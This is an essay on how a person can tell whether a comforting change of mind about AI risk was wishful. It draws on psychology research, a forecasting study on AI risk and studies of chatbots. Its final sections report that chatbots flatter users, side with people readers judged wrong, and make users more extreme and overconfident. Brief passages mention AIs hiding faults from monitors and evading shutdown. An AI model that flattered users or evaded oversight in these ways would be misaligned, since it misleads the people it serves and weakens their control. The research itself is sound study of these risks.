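The experiments conflict much less once we consider what people had to report. Those who chose homes reported how much they cared about features they had looked at and thought about. The shoppers would have had to report the effect of something they had never considered as a reason. The same person might know that she cares most about a home's size but not that she tends to favour whichever home she sees last.

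The delay matters too, although even a prompt report can be wrong, as the shoppers' were moments after they chose. Nisbett and Wilson expected reports to get worse with time, because people forget what was in front of them and fill the gaps with the usual explanations for such behaviour. By June, Mara may be describing why people in general find essays convincing. She may also misremember what she believed before she read this one.

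Finally, people may be worse at reporting their reasons when the truth is unwelcome, though these experiments don't establish that. The people judging stockings had no strong reason to hide the effect of position from themselves, and they still missed it. Mara would have two reasons to avoid finding a wish behind her revision. She might have to give up some of her relief, and she would have to admit that she had been less fair-minded than she likes to be.

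Mara is therefore probably right that the passage about planted faults mattered more to her than, say, the author's reputation. People in the home experiments reported this kind of thing well, though they did so after 100 choices and without a two-month delay. But this doesn't tell her whether she was wishful, because a wish may have made one of the arguments seem better than it was, rather than being a separate consideration that she weighed alongside them.

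The model of the homes can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose the passage about planted faults had a weight of 0.6 in Mara's judgement. On a calm day, she would have scored the strength of its evidence at 0.5, but in April, when she badly wanted the passage to be true, she scored it at 0.9. Its contribution to her judgement rose from 0.30 to 0.54. If someone asks how much the passage mattered compared with the rest of the essay, she can truthfully say she gave it more weight than anything else. The error is in the score of 0.9, which felt to her like a fact about the essay. Morris and colleagues didn't test for this kind of error, because their tables gave people the size of each home and the quality of its kitchen.

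Mara could thus name the same passage, and be right, whether her revision was wishful or fair-minded. If she would name it 80% of the time in either case, the diagnostic value of her answer is 0.80 ÷ 0.80, or 1. Her friend can believe her answer and still have no more reason than before to think that the revision was unmotivated.

Mara is even less likely to discover through introspection why she stopped reading. Nisbett and Wilson predicted that people would rarely name something that didn't happen as an influence on their judgement, because it is much less noticeable than something that did. Mara can remember what the essay said, but not the objections in a gloomy reply she never opened. She may remember thinking she had read enough. In Ditto and Lopez's experiment with cards, people who disliked a student needed fewer unflattering cards to reach a firm conclusion, and presumably they also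 felt they had seen enough. Mara can't tell from that feeling whether she would have kept reading if the essay had been gloomy.

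## Questions people can put to themselves to find a motive

Mara didn't read a gloomy essay in April, so she has no memory of judging one. But she can imagine reading one, and several writers on reasoning recommend exercises of this kind. If she asks herself why she believed the hopeful essay, she will probably answer that it was convincing. Asking whether she would have believed it if its conclusion had been gloomy requires her to predict her own reaction, and the answer may surprise her.

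Julia Galef collected questions like this in her book *The Scout Mindset* (2021). She had co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on reasoning. In Clearer Thinking's *Scout and Soldier Mindsets (with Julia Galef)* (2021), she recalled assuming at first that people would reason better once they had learned about biases and fallacies. She came to think they lacked the motivation to apply this knowledge to their own beliefs. She calls that motivation scout mindset, because a scout may hope for a bridge across the river but draws one on the map only if it's there.

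Galef told MBS.works (2021) that even people who accept that they are biased find it very hard to notice in the moment that they are rationalising. Her questions are meant to get round this difficulty. In his *Book Review* of *The Scout Mindset*, the blogger Scott Alexander explains that you imagine a similar question in circumstances that would bias you in the opposite direction. If your opinion stays the same, it is probably honest, and if it flips, bias probably produced it. Experimenters do roughly the same thing when they assign people different things to fear, except that here it happens in one person's imagination. The test is free, and Mara can use it on every article she reads, including those no critic will ever discuss with her.

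### Galef's thought experiments

In the selective sceptic test, you ask yourself how credible you would find the same evidence if it supported the other side. Quillette's *Five Lessons from Julia Galef's 'The Scout Mindset'* (2022) retells how Galef used it on a study which claimed that the opposite of scout mindset makes people more successful. She looked for flaws in the study's methods and found plenty. Then she asked herself what she would have done if the study had found the reverse, and realised that she would gladly have put it in her book. She went back over the studies she had been planning to cite and dropped most of them.

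In the outsider test, you imagine that someone else has stepped into your situation and ask what they would do. Econlib's *Drop Your Intellectual Defenses* explains that the newcomer isn't burdened by what you did in the past. Galef's example is the chipmaker Intel, which was losing the market for memory chips to Japanese companies in 1985. Andy Grove, its president, asked his colleague Gordon Moore what a new chief executive would do. Moore said a newcomer would get out of memory chips, and they decided to do it themselves. Mara could imagine a stranger who has read everything she has, but who slept well all winter and hasn't told anyone that the risk is 10%.

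The status quo test asks whether you would choose your present situation if you weren't already in it. Alexander sometimes feels like defending inches and miles, but he admits that nobody would propose switching to them in a country that already used metres. The test suits choices better than beliefs. A person may have a good reason to stay put, such as the trouble of switching. If Mara went back to 30%, she would have more bad nights. That might be a good reason to stop brooding about AI, but it has no bearing on whether 10% is right.

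Mara could also try Galef's conformity test by imagining that the essay's author had just announced a change of mind. If she then became much less confident in the 10% figure, she had been relying on the author more than on the argument. Another of Galef's tests is to imagine a bet. Nobody could collect on a bet about human extinction, but Mara could imagine staking $1,000 that a stranger with no opinion about AI would find the essay more convincing than its best critic. If she hesitated, she would learn that she was less sure than she had been telling her friend, but not why she had become sure.

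Galef warns that thought experiments can't tell you what is true, according to a reader's *Book Review* on the forum The Motte.

### Mara takes the selective sceptic test

For a fair test, Mara needs a gloomy essay that matches the hopeful one. She imagines one by the same author, about the same company and written with the same care. The company again plants faults in its own systems, but this time its monitoring misses most of them, and the author concludes that AI companies can't supervise what they build. Mara asks herself whether this essay would have persuaded her as much as the real one did. She thinks it would, and feels rather pleased.

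Mara's friend suggests working out how far an equally persuasive gloomy essay should have moved her. The hopeful essay took her from 30% to 10%, which divided her odds by almost four. The gloomy one should have multiplied them by almost four, taking her from 30% to about 62%. Mara hesitates, because she thinks she would have objected that one test at one company can't show so much. But the hopeful essay also relied on one test at one company, and she can't remember making that objection in April.

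The test worked here as Galef intends, but Mara's wish could have influenced it at several points. She wrote the gloomy essay herself, and might have made it a little shrill or given the company a worse reputation. She also had to predict her own reaction, and people who think of themselves as fair tend to predict that they will react fairly, as Mara did until her friend asked for a number.

Even after noticing the difference, Mara could explain it away. She might say that catching planted faults is strong evidence of good monitoring, whereas missing them could just mean the company had planted unusually subtle ones. This could be true, because opposite results from the same test don't have to be equally informative. If a pregnancy test rarely gives false positives but often misses early pregnancies, a positive result is much stronger evidence than a negative one. Mara has to decide whether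 her reason is valid or an excuse, and her wish could influence that decision too.

Her existing beliefs are another complication. Alexander says he would believe a friend who reported seeing a coyote in the Californian hills, but would doubt one who reported a polar bear. People should demand more evidence for claims they have good reason to think unlikely, so treating two claims differently doesn't prove that a wish was involved. In June, Mara thinks a catastrophe is unlikely, so a gloomy essay should seem somewhat less believable to her than a hopeful one. The gloomy essay should have been easier to believe in April, when she was still at 30%. She therefore needs to imagine reading it with the beliefs she had then, which she may not remember well.

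Galef discussed this problem with the physicist Sean Carroll in Preposterous Universe's *Julia Galef on Openness, Bias, and Rationality*. Carroll ignores claims about a space drive that would violate the conservation of momentum, and wondered how to decide which ideas to dismiss and which to investigate. To tell whether she is dismissing an idea because it is improbable or because it is unwelcome, Galef sometimes asks herself whether she would look into an equally implausible idea that she liked. She acknowledged that she had no clear-cut answer.

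Suppose, to use invented figures, that people pass the selective sceptic test 75% of the time when their revision was motivated and 90% of the time when it wasn't. Passing then has a diagnostic value of 0.75 ÷ 0.90, or 0.83, and would lower Mara's probability that her revision was motivated from 50% to 45%. Failing has a diagnostic value of 0.25 ÷ 0.10, or 2.5, and would raise it to 71%. On these figures, the test is more informative than an evening of plain introspection, but most people whose revisions were motivated would still pass.

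### Unread replies and unwelcome arguments

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and one of the first people to warn of an AI catastrophe, suggests looking at where a person stopped searching for evidence. In his essay *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation* (2007), he notes that experimenters usually give people the evidence, whereas someone buying a house has to decide how many houses to see. People have a motive to stop looking when they like their current best answer, and to keep looking when they dislike it. His example of someone who kept looking is the statistician R. A. Fisher, who insisted that nobody had shown that smoking causes lung cancer. Fisher smoked and consulted for tobacco firms, which may have given him a motive to want more evidence.

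Yudkowsky advises people to suspect motivated stopping when they have reached a comfortable conclusion without examining evidence they could have checked quickly and easily. Mara never opened the gloomy reply to the essay, though reading it would have taken her only ten minutes. This is a more promising clue than an imagined reaction because it is something she did, and her browser history may confirm it. It is weak evidence on its own, since people leave most replies unread and she may have been busy.

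She would learn more by comparing how she treated worrying and hopeful articles. Suppose her browser history shows that she looked for a rebuttal after eight of the ten worrying articles she read in the winter, but after only one of the ten hopeful ones she read in the spring. Being busy might explain part of the difference, but her old estimate of 30% wouldn't, since it should have made her more inclined to doubt the hopeful articles.

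Yudkowsky's *Leave a Line of Retreat* (2008) tries to weaken the motive instead of detecting it. The essay recommends that you picture the world in which the frightening idea is true, and plan what you would do, before you consider how likely it is. Someone who dreads losing their job, for example, would work out how long their savings would last and what other jobs are available before judging the chance of being laid off. Galef describes doing something similar after being inconsiderate to a friend. She spent a week finding reasons not to apologise, then worked out what an apology would sound like. It seemed bearable, and she quickly saw that she owed one.

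Planning for extinction is harder than planning an apology, because there is nothing to do afterwards. But in June Mara only has to face the possibility of believing in a 30% risk again. She lived with that belief from January to April, and could plan to cope with it better this time, perhaps by seeing a doctor about her sleep and reading no news about AI after dinner.

In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, one reader objected that visualising a different reality isn't a good argument. That is true, but Yudkowsky offers it as preparation for weighing arguments. The online experiments by Engelmann and colleagues raise a more serious doubt, because a larger possible loss made people more anxious without clearly making them more wishful. If reducing anxiety also has little effect on wishful thinking, Mara could become calmer about a 30% risk and still be almost as biased. Yudkowsky adds that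 the technique requires some honesty to begin with, because you have to admit which ideas scare you and then really accept the premise.

Seth Herd watches for a reluctance to engage with particular arguments. He can often trace it to his feelings about the people who make them, or to how he would feel if the arguments were right. For example, he noticed that he had been avoiding writing about motivated reasoning because he feared doing it badly. He thinks the habit helps, but he doesn't know how often he catches important biases. Someone who has caught ten biases would feel the same whether they had missed one or a thousand. Herd also suspects that people often stop thinking when they like the conclusion they have reached. Each step of their reasoning can then be correct, so they have no error to notice.

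### Considering the opposite

The psychologists Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested something very close to the selective sceptic test in *Considering the opposite*, long before Galef named it. They gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies to read, one indicating that the penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One group of participants received no special instructions. The researchers asked a second group to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror, and a third to consider at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

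Without special instructions, people on each side thought the study supporting their own view was better and more convincing, and they reported that their views had become stronger. Telling people to be unbiased made no real difference. People who considered the opposite result judged the two studies much more evenly, and their views did not move further apart.

In a second experiment, participants chose questions to find out whether a stranger had a particular personality type. People given this task tend to choose questions that suit the type they have been told to look for. As in the first experiment, drawing participants' attention to the opposite type reduced the bias more than asking them to be fair. About 150 people took part in the two experiments.

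Comparing the two instructions is useful because both made it obvious that the researchers wanted fair answers, so a wish to please them should have affected both groups. But the instruction to consider the opposite also told people what fairness would look like, so some may have evened out their ratings without becoming any less biased in their thinking.

Later work supports parts of this picture. In 2006 the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge asked people to set their feelings aside and judge political arguments objectively. The people with the strongest views and the most knowledge still spent 25% to 50% longer on arguments they disagreed with, mostly looking for faults. As in 1984, telling people to be objective didn't make them even-handed.

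Considering the opposite has also reduced anchoring, a different bias in which people's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have just heard. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer reported in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000) that anchoring was weaker when people listed reasons why the number might be wrong, even among experts making estimates in their own field. Anchoring doesn't depend on wanting a particular answer, so this research supports the exercise more as a general aid to judgement than as a remedy for wishful thinking.

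One of the problems that the 1984 exercise seemed to cure may be rarer than psychologists then thought. In three large survey experiments, Guess and Coppock (2020) found no sign that reading opposing evidence hardened people's views. People generally moved towards the evidence. This doesn't contradict the finding that matters for Mara, that people judge studies more kindly when those studies support their views.

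The exercise can also backfire. In 2002 Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker told people how a historical conflict had ended, then asked them to list ways it could have ended differently. Those who had to list ten thought the real outcome had been more predictable, apparently because they found it hard to think of ten. If Mara tries to find ten flaws in the hopeful essay and gets stuck after three, she may wrongly conclude that it was almost flawless. She would do better to look for two or three good ones.

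### Finding a motive and improving a judgement

Mara could use these exercises to find out whether a wish influenced her in April, or to make a better estimate now. The experiments support the second use much more. The researchers in 1984 didn't ask participants to work out whether they had been biased. They detected the bias by comparing people on opposite sides. It was smaller in the group that had considered the opposite, but any one person in that group might have been fair from the start.

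Suppose Mara considers the opposite, thinks of two good objections to the essay, and raises her estimate from 10% to 15%. This wouldn't show that a wish had lowered it to 10%, because a fair-minded reader who hadn't thought of those objections in April would also raise their estimate after thinking of them in June. The size of the change might be a weak clue, but 15% is the better estimate whatever the reason for the earlier drop.

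The participants also considered the opposite while they were reading. Mara has already read this essay, so she can do that only with the next one. If it describes a safety test, she could ask her friend to cover up the result, so that she doesn't have to imagine a different one. Before looking, she could decide how much each possible result should change her estimate. Her wish would then have less influence on how she judged the method, because she wouldn't know which verdict would comfort her.

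Training has also improved people's judgement. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Carey Morewedge and colleagues had people play a computer game or watch a video about biases. One of their two experiments covered the bias blind spot and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already thinks. The game, which gave players practice and personal feedback, reduced their bias scores by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months or more later. The video reduced them by about 19% or more at both times. Early attempts at such training had mostly failed, so these results are encouraging.

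People who do better on test questions soon after a course about bias may not decide better when nobody mentions bias. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested 290 graduate students without telling them. The students took the training at different times and, in an apparently unrelated class, solved a business case modelled on the fatal decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Those who had already done the training were less likely to choose the worse option, which an incomplete look at the evidence seemed to support. The teaching timetable determined who trained first, so the comparison is nearly as good as a randomized one.

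However, the students had no reason to hope for a particular answer, and they solved the case in a single class. Neither study shows that training helps someone who has worried about a question for months, or that trained people can tell which of their past judgements were biased. In 2026, Herd still called his own suggestions for reducing motivated reasoning speculative.

### Whether relief is a sign

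Mara's friend still suspects that her relief gives her away. Relief alone can't do that, since an honest comforting revision brings it too.

Mara might learn more from the details of her relief. Perhaps she began to feel better when she read the essay's title, before she had seen any argument. That would show she was hoping for good news as she read, but anyone who had slept badly for months would have felt the same, including someone who went on to read the essay fairly.

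Her relief might also be too large. She still thinks there is a one in ten chance of extinction or permanent collapse, which most people would find terrifying in any other context. If she sleeps as though the danger had passed, her feelings don't match her estimate. This mismatch is common among fair-minded people too, because fear is seldom proportional to probability. But it gives her a reason to ask whether she really believes 10%, and the imagined bet is a better way to find out.

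Mara's reaction when something threatens her relief is probably a better clue. Galef told Carroll that she can't honestly say an idea isn't worth her time if she doesn't want anyone to investigate it and gets angry when people take it seriously. Suppose the friend offers to read the gloomy reply and summarise it, and Mara snaps at her. If 70% of people whose revision was motivated would react like that, and 50% of people whose revision was honest, the diagnostic value is 1.4, which would raise the probability that Mara's was motivated from 50% to 58%. The figure for honest revisions is high because people who are finally sleeping well don't welcome bad news, however they came to feel better.

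Mara would introduce a new bias if she distrusted anything comforting just to be safe. Suppose she reads four gloomy articles and four equally strong hopeful ones. Each gloomy article should double her odds and each hopeful one should halve them, so a fair reader who starts at 30% ends at 30%. If Mara counts the hopeful articles at half strength, each multiplies her odds by 0.71 instead of 0.5, and she ends at 63%. Her discount would be correct only if her wish had been making hopeful articles seem twice as strong as they were, and she can't learn that from feeling relieved.

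## Critics: an adversarial collaboration on AI risk, and advice from chatbots

Mara's friend has kept her messages. In February, when a company published a reassuring report about its own safety tests, Mara wrote that companies shouldn't mark their own homework. In April she sent her friend the hopeful essay and called it the first real data she had seen, although that company had also run the test itself. The change may be justified, since the second test could have been much better than the first. Mara has forgotten the February message and would not have thought to question the change herself, but her friend can ask her about it.

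The messages also show which objections Mara has dropped. In January she gave two reasons for her 30%: AI systems might hide their faults from the people monitoring them, and companies in a race might release systems they knew to be unsafe. The essay was only about monitoring. If each reason accounted for half of her estimate, an essay that fully refuted the first would have brought her down to 15%. She came down to 10%, and hasn't mentioned the race since. She may have found an answer to it elsewhere, or she may have stopped thinking about it once she could sleep. Her friend may be able to tell which if Mara shares what she read that spring.

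### What other people judge better

Research on personality gives some guidance on when to trust the friend over Mara. In *Who Knows What About a Person*, the psychologist Simine Vazire (2010) proposed that people are better than others at judging their own hard-to-observe traits, such as proneness to anxiety, but worse at judging their own traits that are very good or bad to have. Vazire tested this by comparing how accurately people judged themselves with how accurately their friends and relatives judged them.

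In an Association for Psychological Science article, Vazire reports that some people overrated themselves on traits such as intelligence and beauty while others underrated themselves, so self-ratings had almost no relationship to reality. People close to them gave very positive ratings, often higher than the self-ratings, but still rated the cleverest people above the less clever ones. A loving friend can therefore be too generous to everyone and still notice differences that people miss in themselves.

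On this evidence, the friend should believe Mara about how frightened she was in January. It is harder to judge whether Mara is fair-minded, because fairness is hard to observe and people like to think they have it. Vazire, replying to comments on an essay for the National Humanities Center (2010), wrote that in such cases people usually judge themselves less accurately than others do, but agreed with one commenter that this holds only if the others are the right people. A colleague who has watched Mara change her mind about a dozen things would be a better judge than someone she met last week.

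Vazire studied lasting traits, whereas Mara wants to know about one evening in April. A good judge of her character could help her choose a starting probability that her change of mind was wishful, perhaps 30% instead of 50%, but even a very fair-minded person can sometimes be wishful.

### When explaining yourself helps

The friend could also influence how Mara thinks by expecting an explanation. Tetlock's experiments had suggested that the timing matters. In 1999 he and Jennifer Lerner reviewed the research on accountability and concluded that most kinds don't make people more self-critical. Accountability helps most when people learn, before they have formed an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to someone whose views they don't know. It also helps if the listener is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, wants accuracy, and cares more about how people reached their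 conclusion than about what it was.

People who know what their listener thinks tend to drift towards that view, which saves them the trouble of thinking, but once they have committed themselves, they look for ways to defend what they said. Mara had told people 10% before her friend questioned her, and she knew that her friend was more worried than she was. So a demand for reasons would probably have led her to produce more arguments for 10%, whether or not it was right.

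### Eight weeks of argument

The most thorough attempt to have people criticise each other's views on AI risk took place in April and May 2023, when the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, organised an adversarial collaboration. In this kind of study, people who disagree work together to find out why they disagree and what would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reported the results, which the journal *Risk Analysis* published in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

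The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts, and the other two were experts in fields related to catastrophic risk. All 11 sceptics had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded the project. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a permanent collapse by 2100, which is almost exactly Mara's definition of catastrophe.

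The sceptics began by reading a series of essays on why this century might be decisive for humanity, along with other material on AI risk. Most also attended question-and-answer sessions with experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they tried to summarise each other's views. Between calls, participants argued on a private forum, where moderators stepped in if anyone became combative. Sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for concerned participants.

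The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe. Participants and researchers came up with about 250. The researchers picked 33 for forecasts of about ten minutes each, and had participants spend about an hour on each of the best four.

| | Sceptics at the start | Sceptics at the end | Concerned at the start | Concerned at the end |
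|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median estimate | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean estimate | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Highest estimate | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The concerned group's median estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 170 times theirs at the end. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Among the sceptics, five raised theirs, four lowered them, and one changed an estimate only to correct a typing error.

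Even these small movements didn't all come from the discussions. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously. Three of the six participants who became less worried gave this growing concern as their reason. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely. Of the other three, one had thought about how rarely other species had died out after humans arose, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, and one gave no reason.

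### Why so little changed

Critics of the 2022 tournament had suggested that the two sides hadn't really listened to each other. Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against this. At the end, they asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the arguments people gave for their opponents mostly matched the ones the opponents gave themselves. The concerned group knew, for instance, that sceptics think it would be very hard to kill everyone. Some participants still complained that the other group had misunderstood them, and the researchers accept that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach.

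Different expectations about the next few years didn't explain much of the disagreement either. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

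This is partly arithmetic. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect to become much more worried. If she thought there was a 20% chance that some discovery would raise her estimate to 1%, that possibility alone would contribute 0.2 × 1% = 0.2%, twice her present estimate, so she ought to raise her estimate now. A person with a very low estimate must therefore think that alarming evidence is unlikely to turn up, however open-minded she is.

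The groups agreed more about the distant future. Both thought AI was about 90% likely to outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group at 40%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a severe fall in well-being. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic not until 2450.

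Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to broader worldviews. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that other large mammals have often died out when humans arrived. Neither starting point is a claim about AI that resolving a crux by 2030 could settle.

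The researchers also mention motivated thinking as a possible influence, but leave the question open. For both groups, whether their own peers would change their minds was among the most informative cruxes. People might follow their peers to fit in, or they might reason that if sensible people have changed their minds, something important must have happened. The researchers think the second explanation is more likely. An outside observer would see the same change of estimate in either case, which would make it hard to tell whether motivated thinking was involved.

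### Persuading someone and detecting a motive

The critics in this study did little to change their opponents' minds, though its design makes their effect hard to measure precisely. The institute chose people who disagreed strongly and mostly knew the subject already, and it had no comparison group that followed the news that spring without talking to opponents. Mara is less committed than the participants were, so a good critic might shift her view further.

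People who didn't change their minds weren't necessarily protecting a belief they wanted to hold. Someone who had already considered the strongest objections had no reason to change her mind when she heard them again, and someone with a motivated belief would have held firm too. Unless one kind of person holds firm more often than the other, doing so for 80 hours has a diagnostic value of about 1.

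The study didn't test whether critics can detect the motive behind a change of mind. The participant who went from 60% to 30% made a larger revision than Mara's, and presumably a welcome one. It might have been wishful or a sensible response to the news. The five concerned participants who kept their estimates had seen much of the same news, but they may have expected it or judged it less important. Nobody asked the sceptics which explanation was right, and there would have been no way to check their answers.

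Researchers could adapt the shock experiments to run such a test. They would frighten a random half of the participants, have everyone explain their judgements of the same evidence, and ask critics to identify who had been frightened. If the critics did no better than chance, Mara would know not to rely on her friend's verdict, however perceptive it seemed.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study wondered whether the concerned participants trust long theoretical arguments on most subjects or only on this one. Critics could already check this. If the participants trust such arguments only here, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. The same check would work on Mara. If she normally dismisses companies' reports about themselves and accepted only this one, her friend has found an exception that needs explaining.

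### An hour at Harvard

A much shorter event changed more minds. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then spent 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares what 89 audience members thought before and after the event.

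Respondents chose from seven ranges of probability. The median answer rose from the range around 50% to the range around 70%, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people didn't change their answer, but 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their answer and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their answer, and two lowered it.

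These numbers aren't comparable with Mara's, because respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and some may have felt expected to be more worried afterwards, although the survey was anonymous. But the contrast with the adversarial collaboration makes sense, because an argument is more likely to move someone who hasn't heard it, and the newcomers at Harvard had heard much less than the people who argued for eight weeks.

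Confidence also rose, and it tended to rise more in people whose estimates went up. Kestin and Soares take this as further evidence that people were really updating their beliefs. It may be, but it doesn't show that they were updating for good reasons. A frightened person persuaded by a good speaker would also feel more confident afterwards, and so might a tired person who had just read a hopeful essay.

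The study weakens one argument Mara's friend might make, that nobody fair-minded would drop 20 points because of a single essay. The newcomers at Harvard who changed their estimates moved by an average of about 20 points after one evening, in a direction most people would find unwelcome. The wide ranges exaggerate small changes, and Mara wasn't a newcomer by April. Still, people can revise their estimates a lot after one persuasive source without hoping it is right.

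### Choosing a critic

Mara can choose her critic, and her wish can influence the choice. Some critics could judge her change of mind without looking at her messages. Her brother, who thinks talk of AI catastrophe is science fiction, would tell her she has finally come to her senses. Someone from her old reading group, where most people put the risk above 40%, would tell her she has lost her nerve.

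She could learn little from their verdicts, as some invented figures show. Suppose her brother would be 90% likely to call her fair-minded if her revision was motivated and 95% likely if it wasn't. His approval would lower the probability that her revision was motivated from 50% to 49%, the same change as her evening of introspection produced. Suppose the person from the reading group would be 90% likely to call her wishful if she was and 80% likely if she wasn't. That accusation would raise the probability from 50% to only 53%.

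A critic's verdict is stronger evidence when it goes against the critic's inclinations. On the same figures, there is a 10% chance that Mara's brother would tell her she had been wishful if she had been motivated, and a 5% chance if she hadn't. If he did say so, the probability that she had been motivated would rise to 67%. If the person from the reading group went through everything and said she had been fair, it would fall to 33%. Mara should therefore ask at least one person who would like her to be right and one who wouldn't, and pay most attention if either surprises her.

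Critics also have reasons to want a particular answer. Another reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that people who work on AI safety have more at stake than superforecasters do. If the safety workers are right, they may be among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster loses little by raising a risk estimate from 0.1% to 2% or 3%. The reader accepted that superforecasters may be biased too. For example, a forecaster known for staying calm might not want to be the one who panicked.

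Mara's friend may miss having someone to worry with. She could still be right about the February message, which anyone can read. Her motives matter more when she gives a general impression of Mara's state of mind, because nobody else can check that impression.

### Chatbots that agree

Many people would take Mara's question to a chatbot first. A chatbot is patient, available at any hour, and doesn't need a reading group's approval. But companies train chatbots partly on what users like, and users tend to like agreement. This can lead to excessive agreement and flattery, which researchers call sycophancy.

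Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured sycophancy in 11 AI models. The models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged all the writers to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

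In one of the experiments, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering one ended up about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been right, and were less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Participants often described flattering chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In another experiment, the researchers told some people that the same replies came from a human. People rated the replies lower when they thought an AI had written them, but the flattery influenced them just as much.

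Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that took the user's side with one that disapproved, so part of the difference may come from the disapproval. They had no neutral version because people often took neutral replies as agreement. Similarly, if Mara explains her revision and the chatbot politely summarises it, she may hear approval.

Steve Rathje and colleagues report three experiments on political opinions, with 3,285 people, in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the procedure in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. People talked to chatbots about subjects such as gun control and immigration. The researchers told some chatbots to affirm the person's views and others to question them, while a control group chatted about cats and dogs. Flattering chatbots made people's opinions more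 extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones did the opposite. People saw the flattering chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, much as they can mistake disagreement for bias in each other.

The third experiment tested the effects of praise and one-sided facts separately. Praise accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation, but the one-sided facts did most to make their opinions more extreme. So even a chatbot that never complimented Mara could make her surer of her 10%, if she asked for evidence that AI companies can monitor their systems and got ten accurate examples and no failures.

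*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows why this can mislead even a perfect reasoner. Suppose a hidden rule is "any numbers in increasing order", and someone trying to work it out guesses "even numbers in increasing order". A chatbot that picks examples to fit the guess will offer 2, 4, 6 and then 8, 10, 12. Every example is correct and makes the guess look better, but none could reveal that 3, 5, 9 also fits. A reasoner who treats the examples as a fair sample becomes more confident without getting any closer to the truth. In an experiment with a similar task, people who used an ordinary chatbot that hadn't been told to flatter them grew more confident over three rounds.

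The study that covered the most topics points the other way. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and then some talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet people with opposite leanings ended up closer together if they had talked to the chatbot than if they hadn't. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the chatbot to drive people further apart.

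When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more flattering, people's views converged less, but they still didn't diverge. The researchers think users discount the flattery they have learned to expect and learn from the facts. Similarly, a shopper can learn from a shop assistant who praises every coat by noticing which coats get only faint praise. Participants who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less often, which fits this explanation.

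These results don't really contradict the others. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot, whereas the clearest effects on opinions came from chatbots that researchers had told to flatter. Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard chatbots on political attitudes. But few people had spent months worrying about an investment task, so the results from that task may not apply to fears about AI. Mara could learn something useful from an ordinary chatbot, and would be most at risk if she asked it for reassurance.

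### Chatbots told to disagree

Mara can tell a chatbot to argue against her, which made people less certain in experiments by Rathje and colleagues. The chatbot's style of arguing may also matter. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) describes a study in which a persuasive style led people to reflect more deeply on their own views, while a quarrelsome style led them to strengthen their counterarguments.

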